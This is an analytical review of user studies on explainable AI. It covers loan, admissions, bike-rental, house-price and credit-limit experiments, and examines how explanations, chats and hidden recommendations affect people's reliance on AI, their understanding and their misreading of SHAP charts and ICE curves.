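No group reached 70 per cent, the score participants would have got on these ten loans by copying the AI every time. But He and colleagues chose the AI's accuracy, and always copying an AI that was right only half the time would give a score of 50 per cent, less than the pilot participants managed alone.

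### Understanding and trust

In the paper's hypothesis test, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats, although the abstract reports that the chat interface led to better understanding. On trust, all three groups found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chats did not significantly outperform the dashboard.

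He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively by comparing the three features each participant named with SHAP's ranking of all eleven. The language-model group's choices matched the ranking worst, and significantly worse than those of the other three explanation groups. This group had requested SHAP explanations more often than the two scripted-chat groups.

The measure is flawed because participants named the features behind their own decisions. Someone who understood the model perfectly but thought it relied on the wrong features would score badly. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the language-model group's low scores, since the group agreed with the AI 89 per cent of the time but cited different features from the ones SHAP ranked highest.

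The findings about this group are also less certain than the rest. He and colleagues preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses before collecting data, but they added the language-model group later as a follow-up. Differences between its participants and the earlier ones could explain part of the results.

### The cost in time

TalkToModel halved the time people needed to answer a factual question. In the loan-approval experiment, the chats took longer than the dashboard, perhaps because participants had no particular fact to look up and could keep exploring. Compared with the control group, the dashboard added 12 minutes over ten loans, the own-criteria chat 23, the scripted chat 30 and the language-model chat 40. The language-model chat therefore added four minutes per loan, though a longer tutorial may account for some of that time. At that rate, a loan officer handling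 20 applications a day would spend an extra hour and twenty minutes on them.

The language-model chat also used more computing. Its 61 users asked 1,946 questions, or about three per loan. The system called the model about 13 times per loan, or roughly four times per question.

About 40 per cent of these questions came from the five hints the interface offered. Participants also typed greetings, and some asked whether the chatbot itself thought the applicant was creditworthy. Those participants were asking for a second opinion instead of an explanation. If the chatbot repeats the model's verdict, the user may think two advisers agree when there is only one.

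### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people a false sense of understanding. People tend to think they know how a complex thing works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik and four colleagues tested for this illusion in users of AI explanations in two studies, reported in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021). They showed people a table of loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default for each and SHAP scores as coloured cells. A moderator guided 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online on their own. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the explanations, after writing down how the model worked, after trying to predict its outputs in a test, and after seeing their test results.

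The online participants had also rated their understanding before they saw any explanations, at 4.33 on average. The average rose to 4.75 after they explored the SHAP scores, then fell to 3.64 once they saw their test results. They had answered 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. In the moderated group, ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.73, and much of the drop came before they saw their results, when they had to write their explanation. The online participants spent less than half as long exploring the table as the moderated group and did worse on the test, but they were more confident in their answers.

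These studies clearly show that people overrated what they had learned. They are weaker evidence that the explanations caused this, because no comparison group took the test without seeing the explanations, and a hard test would probably lower most people's ratings anyway.

An explanation may make the illusion worse if its gaps are hard to notice. According to *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), earlier work found that people are especially likely to misread an explanation when they struggle to notice what it leaves unspecified. The paper proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to give new information that is consistent with the first.

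He and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of the illusion. Participants who felt they understood the influential features better were less likely to keep a correct answer when the system gave wrong advice, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation is modest, and the causation could run the other way, since people who had accepted most of the advice may have concluded afterwards that they understood the system well.

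### Other possible causes

Participants using the chats had to view at least two kinds of explanation before they could move on, but they learned this only when they tried to continue. They may have clicked through explanations they didn't want. Even those who read carefully were reading the AI's reasons, and a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction can still sound plausible. However, He and colleagues describe the two-explanation rule only for the chats, and self-reliance was almost as low in the dashboard group.

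The participants also had little reason to check the advice. They earned £4 plus 5p for each correct decision, so accepting all three of the AI's mistakes cost them at most 15p. He and colleagues had set the pay for a 30-minute session, but the language-model group took about an hour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people may accept a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more time or thought than they can give. On this account, the participants could have accepted the AI's advice because they wanted to finish, even if they didn't believe they understood the AI.

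People who make such decisions for a living may behave differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the Prolific workers ended up with the wrong answer 76 per cent of the time and the tutors 66 per cent.

Other experiments have found similar patterns, though not always as strong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations based on features alone, but also less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more encouraging. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.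 But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

That experiment therefore found no clear harm, but the explanations didn't help people tell right advice from wrong either. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in performance between a chat and a fixed set of questions and answers.

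### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, blames the recommendation itself. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you evidence for and against it, but never recommends a choice. Most decision-support tools work like Bluster, and an explanation that defends the recommendation makes it more persuasive. Miller proposes tools that work like Prudence and calls this evaluative AI.

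The argument rests on the idea that people make decisions by forming a hypothesis, looking for evidence about it, and then keeping or replacing it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best performers settled on an early diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. A recommendation interrupts this process by giving people the hypothesis, usually without the evidence against it.

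Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones. The doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the tool might list the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis the same way.

The own-criteria chat in the loan experiment was based on this proposal but left out its central idea. Participants still saw the AI's recommendation before the chat began. The chat then showed them how the features they had named figured in the model's explanations, rather than giving them evidence for and against lending to the applicant. This treats the model as the standard. If a participant correctly rejected an applicant because of a low income and the AI wrongly approved the loan, learning that the model gave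 income little weight could make her doubt her judgement.

He and colleagues found no significant difference in reliance between this chat and the ordinary scripted one. The result counts against adding reminders of the user's criteria to a recommendation, but we can infer little from it about what happens without a recommendation.

### Hiding the recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested that version. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, the system computed a weight of evidence for each price band:

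$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{\text{probability of the feature's value in this band}}{\text{probability of the feature's value in the other two bands}}.$$

If 40 per cent of high-priced houses have excellent construction and only 10 per cent of the others do, excellent construction has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of the "high" band. A negative weight counts against a band.

One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for all three bands but no prediction.

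| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction was enough to reduce agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points. Showing evidence for every band limited the drop in agreement on houses the AI got right. People in this group also gave better-calibrated answers than the other two groups and took no longer.

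The AI in this study was wrong about half of the 12 houses, which favours any design that makes people less deferential. Compared with showing the prediction, the evidence-only design reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, and both kinds of error were equally costly, they would cancel out when the share of correct predictions $p$ satisfied

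$$20.6\,(1 - p) = 6.6\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.76$. With a more accurate AI, showing the prediction would be better. The evidence can mislead too. For one house it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone in the evidence-only group chose medium, but the right answer was high.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) included a design closer to the own-criteria chat. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, most of them with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people wanted before saying yes did. Benk and Miller measured this with a score called the criterion. A lower criterion means that less evidence is enough.

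Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The criterion still fell by 0.21 in a third group, which got a recommendation plus tools for exploring other interpretations. People who had the tools without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were just as affected as the others.

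Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on the task. Participants without AI had a criterion of about 1.2, where zero is neutral, so they said no too readily. The recommendations moved people closer to neutral. In Benk and Miller's example, a search for criminal suspects, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations, but in a search for tumours it could mean fewer missed cases.

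People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they had only a recommendation. Miller had expected exploring the evidence to take more mental effort, and recommends it for important decisions that come up rarely enough for people to weigh their options. Miller accepts that recommendations may still work best for decisions made at scale, which would include those on a lender's routine applications.

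## The admissions and bike-rental experiments

The admissions and bike-rental experiments, unlike the loan-approval experiment, compared interactive help with a purely static alternative. Both tested what people understood, and one found a clear benefit from interactivity while the other found none.

### An admissions algorithm explained in four ways

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm sorted applicants to a graduate school. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and about 70 per cent said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The algorithm was a linear model. It multiplied each of an applicant's 15 attributes, such as test scores, by a weight, added up the results and placed the total in one of four bands from "strong reject" to "strong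 accept".

Cheng and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of five web pages. A control page only listed the attributes. Two interactive pages let people change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. Two static pages only let them scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One page of each kind also showed the model's workings, in a bar chart of how much each attribute added to the total and where the bands began.

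Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more or which band a new applicant would fall into. Three questions were about attributes with hidden names, so that nobody could answer them from general beliefs, such as that better grades help. The group averages below are derived from the paper's regression results.

| Page | Correct out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
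|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Interactivity added 1.8 correct answers when the workings were hidden and 1.5 when they were visible, and people took about four minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report a larger gain, 2.06, but their regression seems to count the control group among the static groups. They also write that all four pages beat the control page, but in their table the static page that hid the workings was not significantly better than the control.

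Trust was the same in every group. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, no matter how well they understood it, and one wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. Visitors who tried Glass-Box had a similar complaint.

Some of the extra correct answers may not reflect understanding. Cheng and colleagues describe the minutes in the table as time people spent using the pages to answer the quiz, which suggests that the pages stayed open during it. If so, participants with an interactive page could enter the details of the applicant in a question and read off the answer, as TalkToModel's users did when they looked up facts.

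Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, that Cheng and colleagues did not test what people could guess beforehand. The scores may therefore not be due to the explanations. This is a weak objection to the comparison between pages, because random assignment spreads good guessers across the groups. The control group's score of 4.6 also gives a rough idea of how well people do by guessing.

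Later studies have not consistently confirmed the benefit. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites both the admissions result and contrary findings, and concludes that interactive explanations "may and may not increase" understanding or performance.

### Help with a weakened bike-rental model

Kruschel and colleagues asked 42 people with decision-making jobs to predict how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour, from features such as the weather and the time of day. Participants could see the predictions of an explainable boosting machine. This transparent model adds up one curve per feature, so plots of the curves show exactly how it calculates each prediction.

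The researchers weakened the model on purpose by training it on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130. Some of its curves became implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in strong winds. Someone who read the plots carefully could therefore notice a mistake and correct for it.

Both groups saw the same predictions and plots. One group could also question a chat assistant, which used an OpenAI language model with access to the prediction model. The other could open a page of questions and answers. The researchers based this page on common questions from a pretest and on the topics the assistant was meant to cover.

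Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned after each one how far off they and the model had been. They then predicted new cases without the help or feedback, for a bonus of up to £8. They also took two eight-question quizzes, one on how the model worked and one on where it went wrong.

| Measure | Chat | Written page | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
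| Understanding of the model (share correct) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 by guessing |
| Spotting the model's errors (share correct) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 by guessing |
| Average prediction error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model alone |

The chat group did slightly better on both quizzes and slightly worse on the predictions, but none of these differences was significant. Together, the two groups made clearly smaller errors than the model.

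The reason they beat it is less clear. They may have learned from the plots or the feedback, or already known that people cycle less in strong wind. Every participant had some form of help, so the experiment can't show whether the help mattered. Kruschel and colleagues present these results as preliminary and plan a larger study that includes a group without help.

### What 42 participants can show

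Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect a different result "even with a much larger participant sample", because the effect they observed was small. But with so few participants, their estimate of the effect is very uncertain.

The paper reports a t value for each comparison, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one sample to the next. For understanding, the difference is 0.03 and t is 0.49, so the standard error is about 0.06. The 95 per cent interval, or the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is

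$$0.03 \pm 2.03 \times \frac{0.03}{0.49} \approx -0.09 \text{ to } +0.15.$$

On an eight-question quiz, the chat could have lowered people's scores by almost one correct answer or raised them by more than one. By the same method, the chat group's predictions could truly be about 10 rentals more accurate than the other group's or 15 less accurate. This range is wide, since people beat the model by only 21 rentals.

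Another way to see the problem is to ask how large an effect the experiment could have detected. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $d$ is in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. With 21 people per group, $d$ is close to 0.9. Understanding scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the chat would have had to add about 1.4 correct answers out of eight.

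Kruschel and colleagues observed a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes about 700 people per group, compared with about 64 for an effect of half a standard deviation. A larger study might confirm their prediction that the benefit is negligible, or it might find a moderate benefit, since the present data fit both.

The bike-rental experiment makes a very large benefit from interactivity unlikely. In the admissions study, interactivity raised scores by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is just above the top of the interval for the bike-rental experiment.

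### The choice of static comparison

The two studies compared their interactive explanations with very different static ones. In the admissions study, the static page that hid the workings showed people 20 randomly chosen applicants. These applicants differed in many attributes at once, so it was hard to tell which one had caused a different decision. People with an interactive page could change one attribute and see the effect on the decision. A better static page could have shown pairs of applicants who differed in only one attribute. The experiment therefore shows that interaction beat a fairly weak static page.

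Kruschel and colleagues gave their static group a much stronger alternative, with plots of the whole model and answers to the questions people were likely to ask. This may be why their chat added so little.

Rereading is an even weaker comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, studied 60 people who had seen static explanations of an image classifier. One group discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chat model the researchers had trained for this purpose. A second group used the same model without that training, and a control group read about the explanations on their own. The EMCEE group had much better comprehension than the control group. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) reported that conversations improved comprehension, while reading the explanations alone did not and made people less accepting of them.

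People who don't understand an explanation gain little from rereading it, but they can learn something new from a chat. These two studies are good evidence that answering people's questions helps, but they don't show that the answers have to come from a dialogue, because a written page can include many of the same answers.

Comparisons with existing material also may not isolate the effect of interactivity. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching people about language models, describes Transformer Explainer, a browser tool that runs a small language model on text the user types. People who used the tool answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read blog posts or watched videos. But the blog posts and videos also differ from the tool in content and quality, which may explain the result.

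Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, compared more closely matched materials. They randomly assigned 605 people to an interactive tutorial on an AI topic, a PDF of the same tutorial without its simulations, or no tutorial. After adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group on a scale from 0 to 1, and the group without a tutorial scored 0.04 lower. Neither difference was significant. With about 200 people per group, the interval for the difference between the PDF and interactive groups runs only from about 0.07 worse to 0.05 better for the PDF.

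Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive simulations are effective, largely because the interactive group improved significantly on three of the four topics. The other groups often improved too. On one topic, the interactive group rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and people without a tutorial rose from 0.46 to 0.58. A significant gain in one group and a smaller gain in another do not show that the two groups differ significantly.

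The null result doesn't prove that the PDF was as good. The test hardly distinguished people who had studied a tutorial from people who hadn't, so it may have been too insensitive to detect a difference between two tutorials.

### People who ask little

In an interactive group, each participant decides how much explanation to see. Kruschel and colleagues found that people made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. Low use reduces the group's average benefit. If a third of the group uses a chat seriously and scores 0.15 higher as a result, while the rest gain nothing, the group's average rises by only 0.05.

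A bank deciding whether to build a chat needs the 0.05 figure, because many of its customers will ignore the chat too. The 0.15 figure is for researchers who want to know whether dialogue can teach people about a model.

Comparing people who asked many questions with people who asked few does not show how much asking helped, because keen participants would probably have learned more anyway. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people in their interactive group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, and typically asked which features mattered most before exploring single features. The others more often went straight to single features or stopped early. The researchers picked these groups by their results, so the questions may only be a sign of motivation or ability, and the comparison does not show that a system should guide everyone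 to ask which features matter most first.

Zhao and colleagues found little or no relationship between how much people interacted with a tutorial and how much they learned, after accounting for time spent.

The interface also influences what people ask for. He and colleagues suspect that the fixed message order in their scripted chats steered participants towards certain explanations.

Static explanations have a similar problem, because people can skip them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read the explanations in detail. It adds that this is hard to check, because a test of understanding may itself prompt people to read more closely.

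Researchers can require a minimum level of engagement, as Zhao and colleagues did by asking participants to spend at least five minutes with the interactive tutorial. The result then applies to people who have to engage, and few applicants who are refused a loan have to. Mathur and Desai instead call for studies of explanations in real conversations, arguing that most evaluations treat an explanation as an isolated stimulus and miss the conversation around it. Such studies would be more realistic, but participants' experiences would differ even more, so researchers would need larger samples and a record of what each person saw.

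### Separating choice from information

An interactive group may do better because it receives more information or because people can choose the information they need. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that many earlier comparisons do not separate these two causes. In the admissions study, for example, people who changed an applicant's attributes saw decisions that the static group never saw.

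Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people to predict whether a model would place someone's income above or below 50,000 dollars. The interactive group clicked on questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window. The static group received a written report with the answers to every question on the menu, in the same order. The interactive group therefore could not have seen more information than the static group, and probably saw less.

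All participants also took a prediction test before seeing any explanation, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. The interactive group did better on the final test. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from that group would outscore one from the static group about 65 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The reported p value of 0.004 appears to come from a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives about 0.008, which is still significant. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the model.

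The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly, or justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a feature the researchers had filled with random values. People who understood the model were less likely to give that reason, so this last filter depends partly on the understanding the study was meant to measure. The remaining groups were almost equal in size, at 54 and 53, but different kinds of people may still have left each one. An analysis of all 200 would show whether the exclusions affected the results.

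Even if the result holds, it may be due to the interactive group reading the answers one at a time rather than to having a choice. The static group saw every answer at once. A static report that spread the answers over several short pages might have worked as well.

Kölmel and colleagues separated choice from information in another way. They gave 64 students 30 minutes to explore a model through counterfactual explanations. The features were labeled with letters so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. All participants could request as many new counterfactuals as they liked, but the groups differed in who controlled the settings for how readily each feature could change and whether it was excluded. One group had fixed settings, the program varied the settings at random for another, and a third adjusted them with sliders.

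| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Understanding did not differ significantly between the conditions. People who controlled the settings explored the most but also found the task the most demanding and frustrating. They excluded features far more often than the random settings did, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

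Like the bike-rental experiment, this study had small groups, with about 21 people in each, and could easily have missed a difference of one point. The model was also simple enough for all three groups to score well. Picking a question from a menu is much easier than adjusting the settings of a search, so the result doesn't contradict Mindlin and colleagues. But the result does suggest that extra control can be a burden when people don't know what to do with it.

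Even the groups with random and user-controlled settings saw different counterfactuals. Psychologists address this problem with a yoked design, which pairs each participant who makes choices with a partner who receives exactly the same material without choosing it. In a study of explanations, the partner would read a replay of the other participant's questions and answers. An experiment with four groups could then separate the possible causes.

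| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full written report against no explanation | The value of the information |
| Replay of another person's questions against the full report | The value of a shorter selection in small portions |
| Own questions against the replay | The value of choosing the questions |

A replay would also work for a chat where people type their own questions and nobody could list every answer in a report beforehand. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in each comparison, the experiment would need about 64 people per group, or 256 in total, six times as many as in the bike-rental study.

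## The Explanation Navigator study

The admissions and bike-rental experiments measured what people learned from explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. Most participants made up an answer without noticing. The researchers then built a chat program that points out the mistake and supplies a more suitable explanation. People who used it made the mistake less often, but still in more than a third of cases.

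Explanatory scope is the set of conclusions that an explanation can support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, had already found that people often draw conclusions beyond it. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation. For each one, participants judged a statement that the explanation settled and another that it left open, and could answer "cannot infer". A chart of how two features change a prediction was the easiest to read, and 85 per cent judged the settled statement about it correctly. Participants did much worse on the open statements. Their best result was with counterfactuals, where 39 per cent recognised that they could not infer the answer. Overall, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised the limit.

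The models in that experiment were a decision tree and a simple weighted sum, and the explanations matched them exactly. So using readable models, as Rudin recommends, doesn't prevent this error.

### One applicant and four questions

The 2026 study used the HELOC data, records of people with home equity lines of credit that FICO published for its 2018 contest. Xuan and colleagues changed the task to an application for a higher credit card limit because they expected participants to find it more familiar. They kept the six most informative of the 23 features, including the share of credit used, the on-time payment rate and the number of loans. A neural network trained on these six was right 73 per cent of the time. It scored applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender refused anyone below 50. Alex, the sample applicant, scored 31.

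Participants saw a SHAP chart of feature importance, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, all about Alex. They answered four questions, and no single explanation was enough to answer all four.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the current value of a feature help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
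| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

It may seem odd that the SHAP chart can't answer the third question. If a feature lowered Alex's score, a higher value might seem the obvious cure. But suppose that a third of applicants have one loan, a third have three and a third have five, and that two invented models give these points for the number of loans:

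| | 1 loan | 3 loans | 5 loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Model B | 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

If the points are added to the score, an applicant with three loans gets a SHAP score of 4 − 8 = −4 from both models, and the SHAP chart looks the same for both. But two more loans would raise the total by 6 points under model A and lower it by 4 under model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. With models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the SHAP scores can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising a feature would raise the output. A score of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. These limits don't apply to some models, such as simple weighted sums. For the others, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running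 the model again with different values, which is what a "what if" question does.

### What nine people read into the charts

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at one explanation at a time, answered the four questions about it and described their reasoning. They usually read the displayed information correctly but rarely noticed when it didn't contain the answer.

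All nine participants tried to rank the features from the ICE curves. One picked the on-time payment rate as the most important because it had "the steepest curve". Steepness shows how strongly the score reacts to a change, but a feature's contribution to the current score also depends on how far the applicant's value is from average. Suppose each percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 points to the score and each percentage point of credit used subtracts 0.5. If Alex's payment rate is 1 point below average and his credit use is 30 points above, his payment rate lowers his score by 2 points and his credit use lowers it by 15, even though the payment curve is steeper.

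Four participants used the SHAP chart to decide which way a feature should move. One looked at three features with negative contributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Increasing the share of credit used would probably make things worse.

Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual's smallest set of changes had mattered most. Barocas and colleagues had warned that a counterfactual can omit the biggest factor if something else is easier to change.

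Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software engineering, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that fails people who don't know the details it hides. A person reads the chart correctly and then has a further question. Whether they can use the chart to answer it depends on how the program computed the chart, which they can't see. They fill the gap with a plausible assumption, such as "steeper means more important", and derive an answer from it. Psychologists use the word confabulation for inventing something in this way while believing it to be true.

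The same chart can be leaky for one question and adequate for another. Ines can reliably learn from her denial notice which four features lowered her score the most, but the notice misleads her if she assumes that the others didn't lower it at all. The illusion of explanatory depth is a related idea about how much people think they understand, whereas leakiness explains where a particular false belief comes from.

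Some of the nine may have been less wrong than the study implies. "Impact" can reasonably mean how strongly the score reacts to a change, and by that definition a steep curve is evidence of it. The researchers also counted it as within the curves' scope when participants added up the effects of several curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. But each curve holds the other features fixed, so the sums are only reliable if the features don't interact, and in a neural network they usually do.

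### Why a dashboard and a chat did not correct the errors

Next, the participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard and answered the questions again. The dashboard contained the answer to every question, but people tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive. One had ranked the features from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart roughly agreed, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another ignored the SHAP chart after failing to make sense of its increases and decreases, and kept using the curves for everything.

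Xuan and colleagues then let each participant question a chat program about one explanation of their choice. It worked much like SimXAI, producing a SHAP chart if someone asked which features mattered most. The program answered the question but did not explain why participants' earlier way of answering it was wrong. One participant read about the SHAP chart and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another asked why the curves couldn't show importance and preferred to keep using them.

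The interviews can't show how common this is. All nine people went through the stages in the same order, and they had already defended their answers aloud, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* found that conversation helped people interpret explanations more than rereading did. The 120 participants tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers by comparing explanations of their predictions. Half of them then discussed an explanation with a human expert posing as a program. This group's accuracy rose from 38 to 53 per cent with LIME, and from 82 to 92 per cent with Grad-CAM, which shows the important parts of an image as a heat map. But a human expert can notice a misconception in a question and correct it, and the chat program in the interviews was not designed to do this. The task also tested only whether people could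 use an explanation, and did not measure whether they knew its limits.

### How the Navigator answers a question

The Explanation Navigator adds that correction to the chat program. Suppose Alex is looking at his ICE curves and asks which factor was the most important for his score. The system responds in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.1, works out that Alex wants to know how much each feature contributed to his current score.
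2. It compares this with a written entry on ICE curves, which covers their purpose, how the program generates them and what nobody can conclude from them. A ranking of features is on the last list.
3. The Navigator tells Alex that the curves can't answer his question, because each one varies a single feature and keeps the others fixed. They show how his score would respond to changes, not what produced the 31.
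4. It runs SHAP, displays the chart and explains why this chart does answer the question. The curves stay on the screen, so Alex can compare the two.

If Alex had asked whether a better payment record would raise his score, the Navigator would have answered directly from the curves.

The design draws on research into how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone is often not enough, because the old belief can survive alongside it. Texts work better if they identify the false belief, explain why it is false and offer an alternative. The Navigator mentions only the limit that matters for the question. Xuan and colleagues argued in 2023 that listing everything an explanation leaves open would be impractical.

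### The online experiment

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator on 316 people recruited through Prolific, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- The baseline group saw the explanation with a short note on what it showed.
- The scope-warning group could also question a version of the Navigator that stopped after the third step. It told them when and why the explanation could not answer, but gave them no other explanation.
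- The Navigator group had the full system.

All participants first studied two sample applicants, and the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. The explanation had enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Baseline | Scope warning | Navigator |
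|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, unanswerable questions recognised | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions recognised | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP chart, answerable questions correct | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All the differences between groups on the unanswerable questions were significant. Of the six such questions for each type of explanation, the baseline group recognised an average of 1.7 with the SHAP chart and 1.0 with the curves, while the Navigator group recognised 3.9 and 3.6. The baseline scores are very low. Each unanswerable question about the SHAP chart had three or four options, so someone clicking at random would have chosen "cannot tell" about 28 per cent of the time, or on about 1.7 of the six questions.

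These scores are a better guide than the overall accuracy figures in the paper, two of which don't match them. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, for example, the baseline group's overall score for the SHAP chart should be

$$0.4 \times 67.6 + 0.6 \times 28.7 \approx 44.3,$$

but the paper gives 49.3. Overall accuracy is also easy to misread, since someone who always chose "cannot tell" would score 60 per cent.

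The Navigator's benefits had limits. It was no better than the scope warning at helping people answer the answerable questions, and it did not make either explanation seem significantly easier to understand. Its users still drew an unsupported conclusion from, or gave some other wrong answer to, about 34 per cent of the unanswerable questions with the SHAP chart and 39 per cent with the curves. They also took 16 minutes on average to finish the study, compared with 10 for the baseline group.

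Warnings alone had a drawback too. People who received only warnings rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than the baseline group did, although both groups saw the same chart. The Navigator group did not rate the chart lower, and it also found the chat more useful. People apparently dislike being told they can't have an answer if they don't get one afterwards.

### Where the improvement came from

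With the SHAP chart, both chat groups did better than the baseline group on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was the wrong response. Navigator users with the curves also did better. This suggests that the chat did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, since that should have lowered their scores on these questions.

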